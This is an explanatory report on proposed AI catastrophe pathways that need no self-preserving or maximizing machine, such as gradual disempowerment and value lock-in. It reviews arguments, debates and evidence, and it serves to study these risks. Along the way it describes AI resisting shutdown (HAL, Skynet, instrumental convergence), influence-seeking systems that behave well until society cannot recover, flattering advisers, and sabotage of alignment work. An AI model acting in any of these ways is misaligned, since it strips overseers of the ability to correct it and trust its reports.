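# AI catastrophe without a self-preserving machine or a runaway maximizer: the proposed pathways, the evidence and how well safety research covers them

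## Two familiar AI catastrophe stories and what they leave out

An AI catastrophe is a society-wide or global disaster that artificial intelligence helps cause. Writers on the subject have mostly told one of two stories. In one, a machine resists being switched off. In the other, a machine pursues a single goal without limit and uses up what people need. Newer work describes catastrophes that require neither machine. This work is still unfamiliar to most people. When CBS News introduced its audience to one such account in October 2026, its headline described the scenario as one that readers wouldn't know and that might be harder to prevent than any other.

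In this report, a *pathway* is a causal sequence from the development or use of AI to a catastrophic outcome. *Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system does what people want. The word also applies to social systems, so a market or a state can be well or badly aligned with the people who live under it. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do or what it tends to do. The two differ, since a model may be able to write a working computer virus but hardly ever do so.

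### The machine that resists shutdown

In the *self-preservation template*, an AI causes catastrophe by resisting shutdown or defending its own existence. The standard examples are HAL 9000 and Skynet. HAL, the ship's computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, reports a fault in the spacecraft's antenna. The report appears to be wrong, and two astronauts discuss disconnecting HAL where they think it cannot hear them, but it reads their lips. It kills one of them outside the ship, locks the other out and cuts the life support of the crew members in hibernation. Skynet, a military computer network in *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war when its operators try to deactivate it.

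Both plots include a hazard that could do damage without a machine rebellion, though each story mainly uses it to set one up. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of *2001*, the hazard is contradictory instructions. HAL has a general duty to report information accurately and specific orders to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew. It cannot reconcile the two, and if the crew were dead, it would no longer need to lie. In the second *Terminator* film, the hazard is wholesale delegation. The United States removes human decisions from strategic defense before Skynet turns on anyone.

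### The paperclip maximizer

The second story comes from philosophy. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes a hypothetical superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Its well-meaning programmers mistakenly give it the top goal of making paperclips. It then converts the Earth, and later growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. This is the *maximizer template*, in which an AI causes catastrophe by pursuing one fixed goal without limit.

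*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the fear of machine domination back to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines whose purposes do not match ours. It also retells a thought experiment attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. In these accounts, machines harm people because people are in the way or made of useful atoms, not out of hatred.

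Bostrom's 2003 paper also described two dangers that are less famous than the paperclips and don't depend on an absurd goal. The creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves. Or the superintelligence might bring about a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable by present standards but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

### How instrumental goals connect the two stories

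An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues as a means to something else. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument about such goals in a 2008 conference talk. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. Omohundro's example is a chess robot. Shutdown is among the worst outcomes for the robot's goal because, as *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later put it, "being turned off means that you play no chess", so the robot will act to prevent it. The robot will also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these would help it play more chess.

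Omohundro uses the expected utility theorem from economics to argue that real systems would come to behave like this idealized robot. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome according to how desirable it is. The theorem, as he uses it, holds that an agent must act as if it were maximizing the expected value of some such function, or else others can exploit it. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, spending money and fuel without ending up better off. Omohundro argues that an AI that can inspect and modify itself would find and remove such weaknesses, and so come to resemble a maximizer even if it did not start as one. It would also protect its utility function from change, because a future version with other goals would not serve its present ones.

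Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the argument into the form that most later writers use. It has two parts:

- The *orthogonality thesis*: more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. Great intelligence therefore does not guarantee benevolence.
- The *instrumental convergence thesis*: some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

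Together, these arguments combine the two stories. Any sufficiently capable agent with a goal that reaches into the future has a reason to keep itself running, so HAL could resist shutdown without fearing death, and the paperclip maximizer would resist it to make more paperclips. A modest goal may not help either. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still gather resources to check the count repeatedly, because each check raises its confidence slightly and, if using resources carries no penalty, it has no better use for them.

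The conclusion is conditional, and Bostrom hedges it more than popular retellings do. Software that can copy itself may care little about the survival of any one copy, as long as its goal survives. An agent that cannot easily turn raw resources into something useful may not find expansion worthwhile, and powerful rivals complicate the picture in ways he does not claim to understand. He also disagrees with Omohundro about coherence. An agent that does not expect to meet anyone able to exploit its inconsistent beliefs loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of correcting them.

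*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) takes this objection further. Exact utility maximization is computationally intractable, so every physical system falls short of it. Grace calls systems that push toward some outcome without being maximizers "pseudo-agents". Such a system might make plans, forecast demand and work competently to make Walmart profitable without ever looking for strange new routes to profit, such as manipulating everyone's brains. Buyers may well prefer this kind of system, because a maximizer with a slightly wrong goal would be a bad product long before it endangered the world. Grace accepts that there are forces pushing toward goal-directed systems, but argues that nobody has shown how strong those forces are or how much goal-directedness a disaster requires.

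The argument seems sound for a coherent agent with long-range goals, but it doesn't establish how closely any particular AI system resembles one. Researchers now run shutdown tests on real models to find out. If Grace is right that most systems will turn out to be muddled pseudo-agents, that lowers the risk from a self-preserving machine or a runaway maximizer, but not necessarily the risk from handing much of society's work to such systems.

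### What the templates share, and a test for leaving them

In both stories, a single agent with a goal opposed to ours seizes control at some identifiable point. Kasirzadeh uses "decisive" for the conventional view, in which an abrupt, large-scale event either kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. She contrasts it with an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

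If the danger is one agent with a bad goal, developers can guard against it by examining that agent before release, monitoring it afterwards and keeping a way to turn it off. These precautions are sensible, but they do much less when the harm comes from the combined effect of thousands of systems, each doing roughly what its owner asked.

A pathway lies outside both templates if it still works when no AI resists shutdown and no AI pursues a goal without limit. The Skynet story doesn't meet this condition, because the operators would deactivate the network before the war started. A pathway in which most firms replace most workers with obedient software does, because the systems' owners have no reason to switch them off, even though anyone could.

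A pathway's speed does not determine whether it passes the test. Grace's outline of the standard case includes a version in which superhuman AI systems take control slowly, by accruing more power and resources than people can. This version fails the test because it depends on agents that seek control. A crash caused by trading programs that all react to the same signal might be over in minutes and would pass. Taxonomies that sort by speed, such as the division between sudden and gradual loss of control in Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), therefore group pathways differently. Deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist group using AI to make a biological weapon, also passes the test, but it is hardly neglected. Chin notes that leading developers typically assess their models for it already.

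Five pathways outside the templates have received less attention:

- *Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without a coordinated AI bid for power. Firms and governments that need people less also have less reason to serve them, a worry that Paul Christiano's scenarios of 2019 anticipated.
- *Value lock-in* is a state in which one narrow set of values or beliefs becomes dominant and very hard to change. It could follow from *power concentration*, in which control over AI, wealth or the state passes to a few people whose AI systems obey them.
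- *Correlated failure* happens when many systems fail together because they share a model, data, a supplier or a way of reacting. A fault that would have troubled one bank or one hospital then troubles all of them on the same day.
- *Institutional drift* is a slow change in what an institution does, as it delegates decisions, while its formal purpose stays the same. A welfare office may still exist on paper to help claimants while its software, tuned to catch fraud, decides who gets paid.
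- Accidents can come from *incoherence*, the share of an AI system's errors that varies unpredictably between attempts instead of pointing in one direction, or from a system that pursues an ordinary task recklessly. How bad the accident is then depends mostly on what the system controls.

Real events can combine these pathways with each other and with the two familiar stories. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that competitive pressure may weaken safeguards, that dependence on AI may leave fewer ways to intervene, and that a catastrophe may speed up disempowerment. For example, a government that had gradually come to run its ministries on one company's model would find it hard to respond if that model, or another one, started to resist shutdown. The test therefore sorts causal chains, and a single disaster may contain several.

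### Three endpoints

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints that would qualify, which can overlap. *Extinction* means that no living human remains. *Irreversible collapse* means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilization, though people may survive. *Permanent disempowerment* means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term course and has no realistic way to regain it, though people may still be numerous and well off.

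Severe harm falls short of all three as long as recovery is possible. Chin sets the bar for a *catastrophic* risk at something like several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, which is far short of existential. Even a disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived, and some might, because human populations are scattered and differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure. Collapse can last for centuries and still end in recovery. Delegating decisions is not disempowerment as long as people keep the practical ability to change the rules and take those decisions back.

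The distinction affects how one adds up the risk. Let C stand for a civilization-scale catastrophe involving AI, E for reaching any of the three endpoints, and Q for the probability of avoiding all three once C has happened. Sienicki and Sienicki then split the total as follows:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and the chance of avoiding the endpoints afterwards is 90 percent. The first term is then 1 percent. Better disaster recovery shrinks that term but may not affect the second, which would include a slow and comfortable loss of influence. Anyone who leaves out the second term is assuming it is zero.

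Permanence is the hardest part to support. A society that has not recovered by some date may still recover later, and people who notice that they are losing influence may fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes two prominent gradual scenarios because their feedback loops only make matters worse and they include almost no organized opposition. The third endpoint also involves a value judgment about whose influence counts and over which decisions.

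### What each kind of evidence can establish

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step of a pathway needs its own support, and the available support is of very different kinds. An argument can show that a pathway is possible and which assumptions it rests on. Researchers can use a mathematical model to work out whether those assumptions produce the outcome, and at what values, but not whether the values hold in the world. Experiments show how particular AI systems behave under conditions the experimenters chose. A case history shows that a mechanism has operated at least once in a real institution, usually with simpler technology and on a scale that people survived. Data from deployed systems show how common a behavior is now and whether it is becoming more or less common, but seldom what caused it. Surveys of experts show what informed people believe and how widely they disagree, but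 they do not measure the risk.

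## The argument that people could lose influence without an AI takeover

The case for gradual disempowerment rests mostly on argument, with historical examples supporting some of its steps. Markets, governments and cultures serve people in large part because they cannot run without them. If AI ends that dependence, they may stop serving people even if every machine does roughly what its owner asked. Parts of this idea appeared in two informal essays before it had a name.

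### Two forerunners

The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* in 2019 as an alternative to the stereotype of a malicious system that surprises its creators and seizes power. The first half is about goals that are hard to measure. Trial and error works well for a goal that someone can measure quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but badly for helping Bob figure out whether he should, because no quick signal shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning can search through an enormous number of strategies, so it makes measurable goals much easier to reach but helps less with the others.

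Society would then come to run on proxies. Police forces would use AI to reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, and would eventually do so by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they tried to use the profits to change the world, their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded. People would spot the early problems and improve the proxies, until that also became too complex for human reasoning. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper" and expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, since for a while people really would be getting richer.

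The second half of the essay describes a sudden catastrophe. Training may produce systems that seek influence, because performing well in training is a good way to gain it. These systems would behave well until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, and a war or serious cyberattack might then set off those failures. This is a takeover story because it relies on agents that seek control. The first half doesn't need such agents, though Christiano presents both as results of failing to build AI that tries to do what people intend.

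Andrew Critch described such an economy in more detail in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his scenario, companies adopt software that first helps managers and then replaces them, and firms that hold back fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities start trading mainly with each other because they close deals faster. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from other firms. Workers retire on generous packages. Regulators have no antitrust case because they look for harm to consumers, and goods are cheap. Eventually industry uses up or ruins things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

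Critch retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks that automate instead of being bypassed, and it ends the same way each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the companies moving in the same direction, so correcting one company's AI would change little.

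Automation and speed alone don't explain why the firms in Critch's story would endanger the oxygen supply, because a fast, fully automated firm could still faithfully serve its shareholders, who need oxygen. Critch fills this gap by assuming that the firms' real objectives are opaque products of training and that their facilities are too well defended to shut down once people object. These assumptions make the last stage look a lot like a takeover.

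### Control through votes and purchases, and control through being needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turned these stories into a general argument about the economy, culture and the state. The proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning carried a version the same year, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The argument has six claims:

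1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, are fairly well aligned with people: they broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, by acting on them, and implicitly, because the systems depend on human labor and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of control weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
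4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence each other, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the rest.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes. They might even lose the ability to keep themselves alive, which would be an existential catastrophe.

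Explicit control covers votes, boycotts, donations and the choice of what to buy. Implicit control is easier to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to be paid, and the customer has money to pay them mostly because somebody needs the customer's work. None of them has to care about the others. Many explicit acts depend on implicit control. A strike, for example, only works if the employer can't operate without the strikers.

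According to this argument, people could lose influence even if no AI wants power. Each system can follow the instructions for its own task while the incentives of society as a whole stop favoring human welfare.

### What changes in the economy, in culture and in the state

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of economic output and pay for labor about 60 percent, so what people want and what they can do shape most of the economy. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI may compete with people in nearly all cognitive work, which would leave them much less other work to move to.

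Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures to replace people with AI. Firms that insist on close human oversight will be slower than firms that don't. A company can copy a trained AI, but it has to train each new employee. Employers of people face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes that mostly don't apply to software. Students and firms also stop investing in a skill if they expect machines to take it over, which makes the replacement happen sooner. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone, and that the output of those teams may already reflect human values less well.

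Economic disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off through investments or government payments but have less and less influence over the economy. Growth would look excellent, which might hide this loss of influence. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. AI-run firms might bid up the price of land and energy, and suppliers might stop making resource-intensive goods for customers with little money. Entertainment could still be cheap and abundant.

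Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture. Ideas and practices compete to spread, and until now they have needed people to spread them. Recipes and crafts spread partly because they helped the people who adopted them. Harmful ideologies spread too, but one that badly damaged its own community tended to disappear as other communities outcompeted it. If AI systems can write, recommend and increasingly read most of what circulates, an ideology could flourish even if its human followers died out.

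Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. Models from unrelated companies now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The case shows that a cultural pattern can spread because machines reproduce it easily. AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent this one, so the case isn't evidence that people are powerless against such patterns.

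States depend on people in at least three ways. People pay taxes, and they staff the police and the army, where they can refuse orders or let a government fall. They also write, interpret and apply the law, with some room for judgment at each step. Even autocrats need productive citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy two generations later. AI could take over much of the work that generates taxes, maintains security and runs the legal system. Governments would have good reasons to let it, because automated administration is cheaper, rival states will be adopting it, and it replaces officials who might take bribes or build their own power bases.

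### The rentier state as a worked example

A *rentier state* gets its income largely from sources other than its citizens' work, usually oil. Such states are the closest thing to a historical test of the argument.

Suppose one government raises $80 of every $100 by taxing what its citizens earn and spend, while another raises $10 that way and $90 from oil. A long general strike then cuts citizens' taxable activity by a quarter. The first government loses $20 of every $100 and has a strong reason to negotiate, while the oil-funded government loses $2.50. The oil-funded government can wait out the strike and spend oil money on keeping the army and the leading families loyal. It also has less to gain from good schools, because its revenue doesn't depend on a skilled workforce.

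The same argument could apply to AI, with data centers in place of oil wells. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies would lose little revenue if its population were unhappy. It might also need fewer people than any oil state has needed. Oil states still rely on human soldiers, clerks and judges, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI might do much of their work.

The analogy with oil states supports only a tendency. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is a democracy, so institutions that are strong before the money arrives may well survive it. The history of oil states is also evidence only that a government can stop needing most of its citizens. Humans still rule these states, so their history gives no reason to think that the rulers themselves would lose control.

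### Why a remedy in one system can burden another

Governments could make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. This would give the state economic leverage over the people who are supposed to control it, at a time when AI was also making it less reliant on their cooperation.

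Protecting people's influence in one part of society can weaken it in another. A government could regulate manipulative AI-made content to protect people from it, but officials would then have more power over what citizens know and believe. Giving voters more direct power would restrain those officials, but it would also make policy more exposed to whatever was shaping voters' opinions. People also can't rely on the systems that still work well to correct those that don't, because influence between systems can run in any direction. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to sway both legislators and public attitudes.

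This shows that remedies have costs, not that they fail. Pensioners already live partly on state money, and in democracies they keep a good deal of influence because they vote. A country where nearly everyone lived that way would be a much harder test, because the government would no longer depend on a large working population.

### Who would own the machines?

Tom Davidson published a critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, in August 2025, and Kulveit and some coauthors replied in the comments. Davidson finds the economic step unconvincing as it stands. He argues that people may stop earning wages, but by default the owners of the data centers are human. If AIs earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to people. If AIs do earn wages, competition may push these down to the cost of the computing they run on, because companies can quickly build more computers and run more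 AI workers. The AIs would then have nothing to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50 percent and hand out the revenue.

Davidson also sees no competitive pressure for AIs to own property, because a person can tell an AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it and still collect the proceeds.

Kulveit replied that ownership might be less secure than it looks. Spreading one's investments across the economy is hard when the economy is changing radically. The English landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs, an example the paper takes from Beren Millidge. Property rights and taxes both depend on a state willing to enforce them, so people would again have to rely more on the state. Money can also be collected in someone's name without that person controlling it.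 For example, Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer has much say over the revenue.

A co-author added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. He also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another commenter objected that such restrictions exclude AIs at least as firmly as people, so they mainly favor well-connected investors over everyone else.

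The authors were not persuaded by the point about subsistence wages either. They argued that companies in competitive markets also spend most of what they earn, yet some still pull ahead, reinvest and build lasting advantages. An AI-run business could do the same, and it could be hard to tax because it could make its own consumption difficult to distinguish from its business expenses. Davidson conceded that the point about tax was interesting.

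Davidson seems to have the stronger argument about whether *humanity* keeps its wealth. Each of Kulveit's examples shows that owners can lose what they have, but each loss requires some further cause, such as a government that stops honoring their claims. Davidson's objection is much less reassuring for most individuals. Davidson himself expects only a small fraction of people to own substantial capital, and a family without shares gains nothing just because other people own the machines.

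### Who would steer culture?

Davidson accepts that AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but he thinks people with money would still decide what to consume. In his view, those who fell for addictive or harmful content would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy people who were flourishing.

Kulveit replies that this treats preferences as given, when culture does much to create them, so anyone who dominates production can also shape demand. As an example, he cites people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous accounts on American political Twitter. They have hardly any money, but he thinks they influence what Elon Musk believes. Davidson answers that humans would own the AIs that produce culture. A co-author is not reassured, because humans already farm clickbait for money, and the AIs' owners would often be shareholders in companies competing to produce the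 most effective clickbait.

One commenter was more hopeful because AI might end the scarcity of engaging advocates, a point neither side had raised. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions because few of the aristocracy's defenders were as witty. If groups that favor human control paid for only 1 percent of AI-made content, that content could be about as engaging as the rest, and people might like it better. Much depends on how far persuasion can move people against their own interests, and the exchange contains examples of this but no measurements.

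### Everyone, or only most people?

Davidson's central objection is that, without misaligned AI, the process would leave some people with a great deal of power. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and he estimates that dozens of people control them. He doesn't see why these people would compete so viciously, or adopt such strange cultural fashions, that they lost control as well. He guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He does accept that the process could concentrate power without an AI-enabled coup, because elites could end up with nearly everything by letting markets take their course.

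Kulveit rejects the idea that a few dozen people would be in control. He thinks the head of a state or a large corporation often serves the institution more than they direct it. A government's AI systems would probably follow the interests of the government as an institution, and officials would end up rubber-stamping what the systems prepared. Making the systems obey the American president personally would amount to replacing the republic with a dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight it.

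Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals. One might also expect an AI that served the state to pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit had again pointed to the British monarchy, in whose name officials still do many things. But a commenter objected that kings did not lose power slowly and subtly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and after the French beheaded Louis XVI, British kings had good reason to give up their remaining power without a fight. On this reading, the AI equivalent is violent takeover in some countries and surrender in the others, which is much closer to the traditional story of AI takeover.

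Another co-author described how leaders could lose power by choice. A ruler might accept an arrangement that keeps him rich and powerful for a hundred years and then leaves everything to his AI. Other leaders would have to accept similar deals to keep up. Leaders who wanted to stop this together would have to agree on how to split the gains from cooperating, and there is no obviously correct split. The co-author's main worry, however, is that safe AI may perform worse than unsafe AI, in which case competition would lead people to use unsafe AI even if engineers knew how to align a system.

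Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit calls an AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Davidson replied that if AI were aligned in this sense, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. He thinks the theory is most distinctive for AI that doesn't seek power but persistently fails to represent people's interests. Yet he doubts that this situation would last, because millions of AI researchers, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, could work on alignment for years. He expects they would make progress unless they deliberately sabotaged the work, in which case the danger would be a takeover.

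Davidson then tried to build the best version of the scenario himself. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs compete, along with hundreds of firms that sell AI products. To keep up, people must use AIs that give them a tiny amount of value and divert over 99 percent of resources to the AIs' own worthless ends. People come to believe that AIs deserve their share, or that nobody needs to care what happens in 20 years, which makes the arrangement feel acceptable. Those who refuse become a shrinking minority. Davidson found the scenario coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still thought a change that large was unlikely.

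### Would people be warned, and would they have time?

An honest AI adviser could interrupt this sequence. A president or chief executive could ask a truthful superintelligent AI whether a policy would make them lose power, and would presumably listen to the answer. One of the authors agreed that such advisers might be enough to avoid coordination failures, but asked why political leaders so regularly appoint bad advisers today.

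AI advisers might also fail to warn people, Davidson suggested, because AI companies may not want to sell systems that tell the public unwelcome things about the companies. Customers and governments may prefer flattery, and a company that sells it might come to believe its own assurances. He considers this a modest risk, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it and that truthfulness may carry over. He also thinks a warning is more likely if people are about to die than if they are about to get a much worse future than they could have had. If so, relative disempowerment is the form that advisers are more likely to miss.

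Davidson's last objection is that gradual disempowerment is less urgent to work on than a sudden takeover or a coup, which people may not see coming until it is too late to act. A gradual process would become easier to understand as it unfolded, and people could use powerful AI to respond. If absolute disempowerment threatened everyone, everyone would also have a very strong incentive to stop it.

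Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process would weaken people's ability to respond to it. Workers would lose the ability to strike before they lost their income, and governments might be able to predict and prevent protests. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation would have more money to spend on politics. Extra time would help only if people recognized the problem while they still had some influence. They therefore propose measuring human influence now, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes.

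### Were people in control to begin with?

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen but said he was "very far from convinced". He saw no real argument that AIs would collude against people, and thought Chinese and American systems were unlikely to cooperate much. He expected decentralized ownership and many checks and balances because cheap imitations of models such as DeepSeek were spreading.

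The argument needs only that firms and governments respond separately to similar incentives, so the point about collusion doesn't affect it. But Cowen also asked when humans were ever in control, and that question does challenge the first claim. The Effective Altruism Forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises a similar objection. The framework assumes that societal systems are aligned enough today for corrective feedback to work, and an error there affects every later step, including the proposed remedies. If governments and markets already serve people badly, people have less influence to lose to AI but also fewer ways to defend it.

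The most radical forms of human disempowerment require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, considers the case for expecting that speculative. AI has become far more capable since the paper was written, but capability is different from power. For example, software may do most of the work in an office without controlling how the office is run.

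### Accumulating damage and organized resistance

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is often grouped with gradual disempowerment, but it proposes a different mechanism, in which ordinary harms from AI wear a society down before it collapses. These harms include manipulation, disinformation, surveillance, discrimination and lost jobs, which are usually classed as AI ethics problems. Researchers tend to treat them separately from existential risk, and the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event.

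In Kasirzadeh's account, society could collapse without AI replacing people. A country might still need all its workers and soldiers but be too distrustful and too badly damaged to get through a crisis. Relative disempowerment, by contrast, could continue indefinitely while people live in comfort. Her hypothesis depends on there being critical thresholds beyond which a society cannot recover, and she leaves locating them to other work.

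Jedlička's objection that gradual scenarios leave out organized opposition applies to both accounts. He cites the textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, the farm laborers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in their 2023 strike. Highly skilled professionals may be better placed to organize than weavers were. He also thinks a single worldwide loss of human influence is unlikely because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently.

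Jedlička adds the idea of a *social singularity*, in which people's expectation of transformative AI causes a break in social life before the technology arrives. Such expectations can be self-defeating, because if enough people believe that AI will make them powerless, they may elect governments that restrict it.

These examples show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance succeeds. Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them. Kulveit and colleagues briefly discuss revolt and argue that AI-equipped security forces could prevent it. The success of resistance therefore depends heavily on whether serious opposition forms before governments automate their police and armies.

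### Need a loss of relative power be bad?

Davidson questions the assumption that handing decisions to AI is a loss. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that a well-aligned AI might get them more of what they want than they could get by deciding everything themselves. He thinks refusing to hand over control in that situation could be a grave mistake.

The English aristocracy, cited earlier as a warning about capital ownership, can also be a reassuring example. As a class it lost ground to industrialists, but many of its members remained comfortable, and most other people gained. Cowen observes that any individual already has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, yet societies hardly ever unite against ordinary people. Perhaps laws could protect humans among stronger AIs in a similar way. If AI systems turn out to have interests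 that matter morally, those interests would also be worth protecting, alongside human influence.

Both comparisons are limited because they come from societies that still needed people. The police officers, judges and voters who protect a weak individual today have their own stake in the rules. Once machines do their jobs, protection depends on how the machines behave and what their owners choose to respect. Kulveit and colleagues also hold that even a comfortable loss of influence would be an enormous loss of potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward goals it chose. That is a judgment about values, and Bales deliberately leaves open whether some forms of disempowerment might be desirable.

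Whether people can reverse a handover to AI may matter more than the handover itself. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, an electorate that lets AI run its ministries is not permanently disempowered if it can still dismiss the AI. But a legal right to dismiss the AI would be of little use if nobody was left who could do the ministries' work.

### The premises that carry the conclusion

Showing that *most* people would lose influence takes fewer premises than showing that everyone would. The argument about most people depends almost entirely on two premises. The first is that AI replaces human labor across most of the economy and the state, including the police and the army. The second is that a major reason institutions treat people well, besides law, habit and conscience, is that they need them. Rentier states give the second premise some historical support, though there are exceptions.

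Owners and rulers would lose power too only if keeping humans in charge is a permanent competitive disadvantage, or if institutions' AI systems serve the institutions over the people who lead them. Those leaders must also fail to coordinate, even though they are few and have strong reasons to try. This is the least developed part of the case. Proponents offer analogies and possible bargains, and the most concrete scenario comes from Davidson, who doubts it.

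To be an existential catastrophe, the loss of influence must also be permanent, and organized resistance matters most in determining whether it is. But the loss need not affect everyone. If a small group kept power and nobody could ever remove it, most of humanity would have lost its influence for good, and the future might hold only what that group valued.

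## The argument that AI could make values or rulers permanent

Every regime so far has changed or fallen. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. If that pattern holds, a small group that gains power through AI will eventually lose it too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that it might not hold. Their subject is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They make three claims about what would be technically feasible once AGI exists:

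1. People could store detailed values and goals far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build AGI-run institutions that pursue those values competently and faithfully until something outside stops them.
3. Such an institution could carry on for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the major powers backed it and armed it well enough to defend itself.

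These are claims about feasibility, not likelihood. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want to build an institution they couldn't later change. They consider the arguments about storage and defense solid but are less sure about faithfulness, because they can't rule out every way an AI's values might shift.

They also define lock-in more broadly than Toby Ord, who applies the term to things that are almost impossible to change. On their definition, values are locked in once everyone with power holds values from a narrow range and is very unlikely to adopt others. This definition covers a ruler who could change his mind at any time but never will.

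### What ended regimes in the past

Finnveden and colleagues list the main things that have made states unstable and ask whether AGI could remove them.

| Cause of change | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign conquest | The defeat of Nazi Germany | A world government, or one power far stronger than the rest |
| Death and succession | New leaders in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems that don't age, or much longer human lives |
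| New technology | The printing press, which helped Protestantism spread | A lead too large for any invention to overturn |
| Revolt from within | A coup that the army joins or allows | AI soldiers and police that stay loyal |

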